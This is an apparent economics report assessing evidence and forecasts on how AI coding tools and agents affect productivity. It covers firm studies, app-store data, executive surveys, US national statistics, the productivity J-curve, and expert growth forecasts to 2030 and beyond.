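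The extra output cost little in tokens compared with a programmer's pay. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while monthly output rose by about 18 pull requests per developer. If AI caused the whole increase in output, each extra pull request cost about $45 in tokens. A programmer who earns $60 an hour and completes 21 pull requests a month is paid about $450 for each one.

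Reviewers carried much of the remaining burden. Each had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the company turned to AI for help. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not collapse, though some faults take longer to appear.

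Gains at most firms are likely to be smaller. The gain was 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A bank or insurer with decades-old software has much more code in older projects. The researchers regard the company's results as an upper bound because its managers were enthusiastic and it paid for unlimited use.

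### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through to finished software. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with an equally active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

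| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this study's eightfold increase in code with a 30% increase in releases. But the eightfold figure matches the effect of agents that work alongside the programmer, which raised releases by 20%. The 30% increase in releases corresponds to a 17-fold increase in code, so even more of the gain was lost between writing code and releasing it than their comparison suggests.

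The pattern implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At that elasticity, the weak-link formula implies that free code would raise output by only 26% if coding had been half the cost of making software. However, lines of code are a poor measure of output, and AI may write longer programs for the same purpose.

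AI's share of the code can be just as misleading, because it doesn't measure how much more software anyone finished. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American developers saved to GitHub in 2025. At the company that tried to double its output, AI had written about 90% of pull requests by April 2026.

More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not risen. Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google's app store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of the new apps had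 almost no users.

The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so total use might stay flat even if the apps improved. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so it could miss some gains. If a wholesaler has an agent write a program that connects its accounts to its bank, the firm saves time even though nobody downloads anything.

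### What firms report

Yotzov and colleagues asked their nearly 6,000 executives whether AI had changed sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years. 89% said it had not, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity was 0.29%.

That average is approximate because executives chose between ranges, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. A firm that gained 30% would therefore raise the average no more than one that gained 6%. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI's customers.

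Light use explains much of the result. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and American employees reported about the same. If AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it, as the August 2024 survey implied, using it for an hour and a half in a 40-hour week raises their output by less than 1%.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. Those in the US expect 2.3%, those in the UK 1.9%, and those in Germany and Australia 0.9%. About half of the average gain would come from higher output and half from employing fewer people. The executives have forecast their own sales well a year ahead, but they have little experience with agents to base this forecast on.

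More companies say that AI has helped their profits. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports that 37% of respondents to an August 2026 McKinsey survey said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% had scaled up their use of agents, compared with 27% in 2025. But the 37% counts any contribution from any kind of AI, however small, so we can't tell from it whether agents have raised earnings.

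Census data are more favourable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that American firms using AI in more parts of the business tend to perform better. It is unclear whether AI causes the better performance, because well-run firms may adopt new technology sooner. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive British firms were more likely to use AI, but few of those firms credited AI with any gain.

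Evidence from Denmark suggests that time saved by chatbots did not quickly reach workers' pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard estimated the effects of chatbots on workers and workplaces there up to 2024 and found almost no change in earnings or employment. Their finding is weaker evidence about output, because output could rise with little change in pay. If a chatbot saved someone one hour in a 37-hour week and a tenth of that gain reached their pay, their earnings would rise by less than 0.3%, which would be hard to detect. The worker might also spend the hour on better work or on a break. The study covers the period before agents came into wide use, so it can't show what happens when software completes whole jobs.

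### National statistics

US output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

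Some analysts think AI is already contributing to productivity growth. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees signs of a structural shift because businesses have been producing more with about the same hours of work. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. In January, ColoradoBiz reported that economists thought AI investment was raising output while hiring slowed. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* describes large productivity gains from AI spending as something economists still hope for.

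The table gives annualised growth rates for four recent quarters, which show why it is hard to tell. The earlier reports come from The Productivity Institute, Quartz (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and The Tribune. The later productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, ColoradoBiz and The Tribune.

| Quarter | Output | Hours worked | Productivity, earlier report | Productivity, later report |
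| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 3.6% | none yet |

Productivity rose and fell with output, because hours hardly changed. This is common over a business cycle, since employers tend to keep their staff when sales are weak, and the same staff produce more when sales recover. Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) attributes the weaker productivity growth between late 2025 and mid-2026 to slow output growth. The share of firms using AI rose in both strong and weak quarters, so AI is a poor explanation for the swings, though it could still have raised the average.

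AI is unlikely to explain most of the improvement in productivity since 2019. ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three years of that period, and at the start of 2024 fewer than 5% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services.

Building data centres can raise output even if nobody does anything useful with them. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that business investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The effect on GDP is smaller than that figure suggests, because statisticians subtract imported equipment. Once the centres open, they can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Faster TFP growth in the industries that use agents most would be better evidence that agents help their users.

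Revisions to productivity data can be larger than the AI effect researchers are trying to detect. In early 2026 the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised the estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the difference adds up to roughly 1% of output per hour. By comparison, executives in the United States reported a productivity gain from AI of less than 0.3% over three years.

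Average productivity also changes when the mix of workers changes. Suppose 80 workers each produce $60 an hour and 20 others each produce $20, for an average of $52. If ten of the lower-paid group lose their jobs, the average rises to about $56, although no individual worker has become more productive. This happened on a large scale in the second quarter of 2020, when many low-wage workers lost their jobs in the pandemic and productivity appeared to grow at an annual rate of 10.1%, according to investingLive's *US Q2 nonfarm productivity +10.1% vs +7.5% expected* (2020). Total hours rose slightly in 2026, so there was no comparable shift, but a gradual change in who gets hired could have a smaller effect.

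An effect as small as the one executives report would not show up in these statistics. Even if Americans' forecast of a 2.3% gain over three years came true, it would add only about three quarters of a percentage point to yearly growth. That is about the size of the gap between growth since 2019 and growth in the previous cycle, which economists still can't fully explain. So the national figures don't yet support the claim that AI has raised productivity, but don't rule out a modest gain.

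### The productivity J-curve

Agents might be making some firms look less productive now because those firms are still learning to use them. Staff who redesign a process or train for a new one create something of lasting value, but national statistics count their hours and mostly don't count what they create as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and later rises above its starting point.

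Suppose a firm's staff work 10,000 hours a month and produce goods worth $50 an hour. For one year they spend a tenth of their hours redesigning the work around agents. That leaves 9,000 hours a month for making goods, so the firm's measured output per hour falls to $45. The following year everyone returns to normal work, and the new process lets them produce 15% more than before. The last column of the table shows the result if the new process were no better than the old one.

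| Period | Hours spent on redesign | Measured output per hour if the redesign pays | Measured output per hour if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | none | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| First year | 10% | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Second year | none | $57.50 | $50.00 |

If the statistics valued the redesign at $50 an hour, the successful firm's productivity would stay level in the first year and rise by 15% in the second. Because they don't, its measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, which makes the technology look worse than it is in the first year and better than it is in the second.

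Computers are the usual precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow pointed out that heavy investment in computers had not produced faster productivity growth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites later research which found that these investments paid off only where firms also reorganised their work, taught staff new skills and let more of them make decisions. Chatterji and colleagues think firms that use ChatGPT are at a similar stage and still learning how to fit AI into their work.

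The dip would be much smaller for a country than for a firm, because firms don't all start at once. If firms with 5% of all working hours began such a redesign each year, national productivity would be 0.5% below its old trend in the first year, 0.25% above it in the second and 1% above it in the third. Rapid diffusion would make the dip last longer, because more firms would be redesigning their work than had finished. In this example, productivity stays below the old trend as long as the number of firms starting a redesign grows at least 2.5-fold each year. Growth that fast can't last long, because most firms would soon have started.

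US productivity figures vary so much that a dip of half a percent would be hard to see, so the J-curve could explain why a large benefit has not appeared yet. But the J-curve is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI caused the strong growth of late 2025, since firms in the first stage, when productivity dips, should have held growth back.

### Telling a J-curve from a technology that doesn't pay

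During the first year, a firm whose redesign will succeed looks the same as one whose redesign will fail. Believers in agents can always say that the gains are still to come, so the J-curve theory can't be tested without a deadline. Before starting, a firm should write down how long the redesign will take and how much it expects to gain. If it planned for one year and is still no more productive after three, the J-curve is no longer a good explanation.

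Firms that started at different times provide a better test than any single firm. Suppose researchers in 2029 compare output per hour at firms that began redesigning in 2025, 2026 and 2027 with similar firms that never began. The earliest group should be furthest ahead if agents follow a J-curve, but no better off than the firms that never began if agents don't raise productivity. The researchers would have to keep counting firms that gave up or closed. The study of AI in American factories found an early loss and later growth among the early users that survived, which fits a J-curve but may partly reflect the closure of the weakest firms.

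The share of hours that staff spend on redesign should also roughly match the fall in productivity. In the example, productivity falls by 10% because staff spend 10% of their hours on the new process. If a firm's productivity falls by 10% but its staff spend only 2% of their hours on redesign and training, most of the loss has another cause, such as checking the agents' work or correcting their mistakes. This work builds nothing of lasting value, and it will continue unless the agents improve.

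At the software company, the number of pull requests rose as soon as developers started using AI and kept rising with use. Time may still have been lost elsewhere, such as in reviews. The growing gain fits the idea that people have to learn to use agents well. But the company could have doubled its pull requests without earning anything more, so a full test would need to compare its revenue, minus the cost of the AI tools, with the total hours its staff worked.

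## What forecasters expect by 2030 and after

Economists can't yet tell from national statistics how much AI adds to productivity, so they build their forecasts from smaller estimates. They usually take the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, multiply it by the share of that work where using AI will be profitable within the forecast period, and then multiply by the cost that AI saves there.

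### Acemoglu's calculation

Many recent forecasts adapt or dispute *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists its inputs. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of American work, that firms would find it profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, and that it would cut labour costs there by 27%. Labour is only part of what a task costs, and his published total implies a share of about 57%. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

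0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

This is a gain of 0.71% after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. AI would change only 4.6% of the economy's work, cutting the cost of an affected task from $100 to about $85.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high because the early studies mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn, while much of the remaining work depends on context. He therefore put the ten-year gain below 0.53%.

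### Which numbers agents change

Doubling any one of the first three numbers doubles the result, to 1.4% over ten years. Doubling two of them gives 2.8%, and doubling all three gives 5.7%, or about 0.55 percentage points a year. The formula works best for small changes, so the last figure is rough.

Agents probably increase the share of work that AI affects. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, compare what the language models of 2023 could do alone with what they could do with extra software of the kind agents depend on. In finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, the share of tasks that AI could significantly speed up rises from about 50% to 80% with this extra software.

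The effect on the second number, Acemoglu's 23%, is less clear. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images, so it is weak evidence about agents. Cheaper tokens and easier installation would raise it, while the cost of checking and of mistakes would lower it. The cost saving after paying for checking should rise if an agent does a whole task instead of helping with part of it.

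Two other sets of inputs show how much these choices matter. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used the same method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's. The last row of the table gives the result of the formula above for each set, with labour at 57% of costs.

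| | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work affected | 20% | 40% | 18–20% |
| Share of that work where AI pays | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 25%, later 40% | about 90% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.7% | 1.3%, later 2.1% | about 10% |

Penn Wharton's 40% is higher than Acemoglu's estimate because Arnon counted more tasks, not because it reflects better AI. Both used the same task ratings, but Arnon included tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu left these out because he took their score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half of each task.

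Anthropic estimated that people finish tasks 9 to 12 times faster with Claude. It applied no discount for unprofitable uses, reasoning that workers already use Claude for these tasks. *AI Economics* attributes almost all of the gap between the headline estimates to the speed-ups. In the formula above, however, dropping the discount raises the result more (4.3 times) than the larger saving does (3.3 times). Anthropic's inputs are also on the high side, because people tend to choose Claude for the tasks where it helps most.

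Arnon models adoption separately, as the share of profitable work that already uses AI, so faster adoption brings the gain forward but doesn't make it larger. If Acemoglu's entire 0.71% gain arrived over two years, AI would add about 0.35 percentage points to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this method leaves out the most important channels, above all research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields used large amounts of computing to make their advances. Arnon also acknowledges that his projections omit innovation and new products, among other things. These omissions matter more in longer-range forecasts, because discoveries made with AI take time to reach production.

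### The forecasts side by side

The table below combines forecasts that Cunningham collected with those of Arnon, Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, and Karger and colleagues. Most rows give the growth that AI would add, but two give total growth.

| Date | Forecaster | Measure | Forecast | Assumed speed of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Acemoglu | US TFP growth added by AI | 0.07 points a year for ten years | AI pays for 23% of the work it can affect within ten years |
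| May 2024 | Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Productivity growth added by AI | 1.5 points a year for ten years | Based partly on electricity and smartphones |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Productivity growth added by AI | 0.8–1.3 points a year for ten years | Gains arrive as they did with digital technology in the US or electricity in 1920s Europe |
| March 2025 | Epoch AI's *GATE* | Total growth of world output | 30% a year by 2035 | AI can do most tasks within two decades |
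| June 2025 | OECD | US labour productivity growth added by AI | 0.4–1.3 points a year for ten years | 30% to about 60% of firms by 2034 |
| September 2025 | Penn Wharton | US TFP growth added by AI | 0.18 points in 2030 | 40–50% of workers within ten years of ChatGPT's release |
| March 2026 | Economists in a survey published by the Chicago Fed | Total US TFP growth | 1.2% a year in 2025–2029 | AI assists 10% of work hours in 2030 |

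Acemoglu's estimate is lower than the OECD's partly because he measures TFP, which usually rises less than labour productivity. But *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), which draws on the OECD's work, puts AI's contribution to American TFP growth at 0.3 to 0.7 points a year, still four to ten times Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to inputs from other studies and got a median of 0.68 points of TFP growth a year.

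The BIS assumed its figure, basing it partly on a 2023 Goldman Sachs report, and then calculated the effect on output and inflation. The two forecasts are therefore not independent evidence. Goldman Sachs forecast nearly 1.5 points a year for the ten years after businesses widely adopt generative AI. It noted that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. This means its forecast may not apply to the 2020s at all.

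Filippucci and colleagues based the OECD's slow adoption path on electricity, the medium path on computers and the internet, and the fast path on mobile phones. The slow path already looks too slow. On the older Census question, 10% of American firms had adopted AI by September 2025, and the logistic growth rate, b, was about 0.5 a year. At that rate, about 90% of firms would use AI by mid-2034 if all of them eventually adopt it. If only 60% ever adopt it, about 57% would use it by then, which is close to the fast path.

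But in the OECD model, a firm that adopts AI uses it for every task it can help with. Most American firms with AI used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions. Filippucci and colleagues have therefore probably assumed that too few firms adopt AI and that each adopter uses it too much, and the two errors partly cancel out. Their range of estimates also doesn't isolate the effect of adoption, because the slow path assumes weaker AI than the other two.

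Forecasts of very fast growth often come from people who work on AI. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei thinks AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as world growth of more than 30% a year, and asked whether it would happen by 2100, not by 2030. *GATE* produces 30% growth under its default settings, but Erdil, its lead author, said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

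### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues carried out the most detailed survey of what experts expect. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between October 2025 and February 2026 with economists from the Chicago Fed and several universities. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average.

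Respondents gave the chance that AI in 2030 would best match each of three scenarios:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
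- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely anyone uses it. The next table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

| Scenario | Chance | GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | Labour productivity growth a year, 2030 | Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | The same, 2050 |
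| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 12.9% | 44.7% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 24.2% | 62.0% |
| No scenario assumed | | 2.5% | 2.0% | 10.1% | 40.0% |

Without assuming any particular scenario, economists also expected GDP to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. That is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, but well above the official long-run forecasts of 1.3% and 1.6% that Karger and colleagues cite.

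If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% chance of growth between 1.0% and 7.0%. The American economy would then be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. Labour productivity would grow faster than GDP, at 4.0% a year, because the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55%. The economists attribute roughly half of that fall to AI.

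Superforecasters expected 4.0% growth in the same case, and the AI experts expected 5.3%, with an interval from 2.3% to 9.3%. No group's median was near 30%.

Economists expect AI to spread slowly. Karger and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of work hours in 2024. The forecast rise to 10.1% in 2030 implies that the share would take about 22 years to climb from 10% to 90%. In the rapid scenario, that climb would take about 12 years. The forecast for 2050 implies even slower adoption after 2030.

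To explain why they expected so little growth from capable AI, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, comparing AI to electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts rest largely on the same historical record as the slow view, so they don't independently support it. Karger and colleagues also warn that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

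Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known ones. Karger and colleagues gave some economists' answers more weight to correct for differences in experience and location, which hardly changed the results. But this can't correct for any difference in interest, and economists with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

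### Whether experts disagree about AI or its effects

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about how quickly it will spread or how well it can substitute for people.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, about 84% of the variance, a measure of how widely forecasts spread, came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Economists who agreed about the chance of rapid progress still disagreed about how fast AI would spread, how long firms would take to benefit and whether new jobs would replace lost ones.

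The 0.3% figure is small partly because these economists expected even rapid progress to have modest effects. The median economist expected it to raise growth by only about one percentage point. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, the same increase would change the forecast by nearly 4 points.

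Both conclusions can therefore be right about different groups of forecasters. Acemoglu used the same formula as Aghion and Bunel, but their estimates differed almost tenfold, mostly because they chose different economic inputs. The gap between these estimates and forecasts of explosive growth has more to do with assumptions about AI. Cunningham's collection includes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, if machines take over all work within 20 years.

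Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists could have imagined different AI systems when reading the same scenario. Some disagreement about AI would then appear as disagreement about the economy. They think this effect was small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher chance, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

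### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth can't be tested yet, but some forecasts about its use and abilities can.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American firms, April 2026: 23.0% will use AI within six months | About 24.5% in October | Slightly too low |
| Anthropic, 2025: a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026 | About $81 billion at the end of October | Far too low |
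| Penn Wharton, 2025: 40–50% of workers will use generative AI at work by about 2032 | 41% in November 2025 | Too slow |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | True only in some places by February 2026 | Too early |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades | Wrong about jobs so far |

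Forecasters underestimated how many people would use AI and how much they would pay for it. Amodei and Hinton overestimated how soon AI would take over most of a job. Five well-known cases can't show how often such forecasts fail, and people are more likely to remember a bold prediction that went wrong than a cautious one.

An older forecast of faster growth has also had little success so far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* recounts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument, which he quantified in 2001, that accelerating technical progress should make incomes grow faster and faster. But American productivity grew slowly between 2007 and 2019 and has picked up only modestly since.

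GDP will be a poor test of the economists' forecasts for 2030. If output fell by 1% in one year instead of growing by 2.5%, average growth over five years would drop by 0.7 points, as much as the gap between the moderate and rapid scenarios. The share of work hours that AI assists should be a better guide to diffusion, because a recession would affect it less and the economists forecast a share three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.
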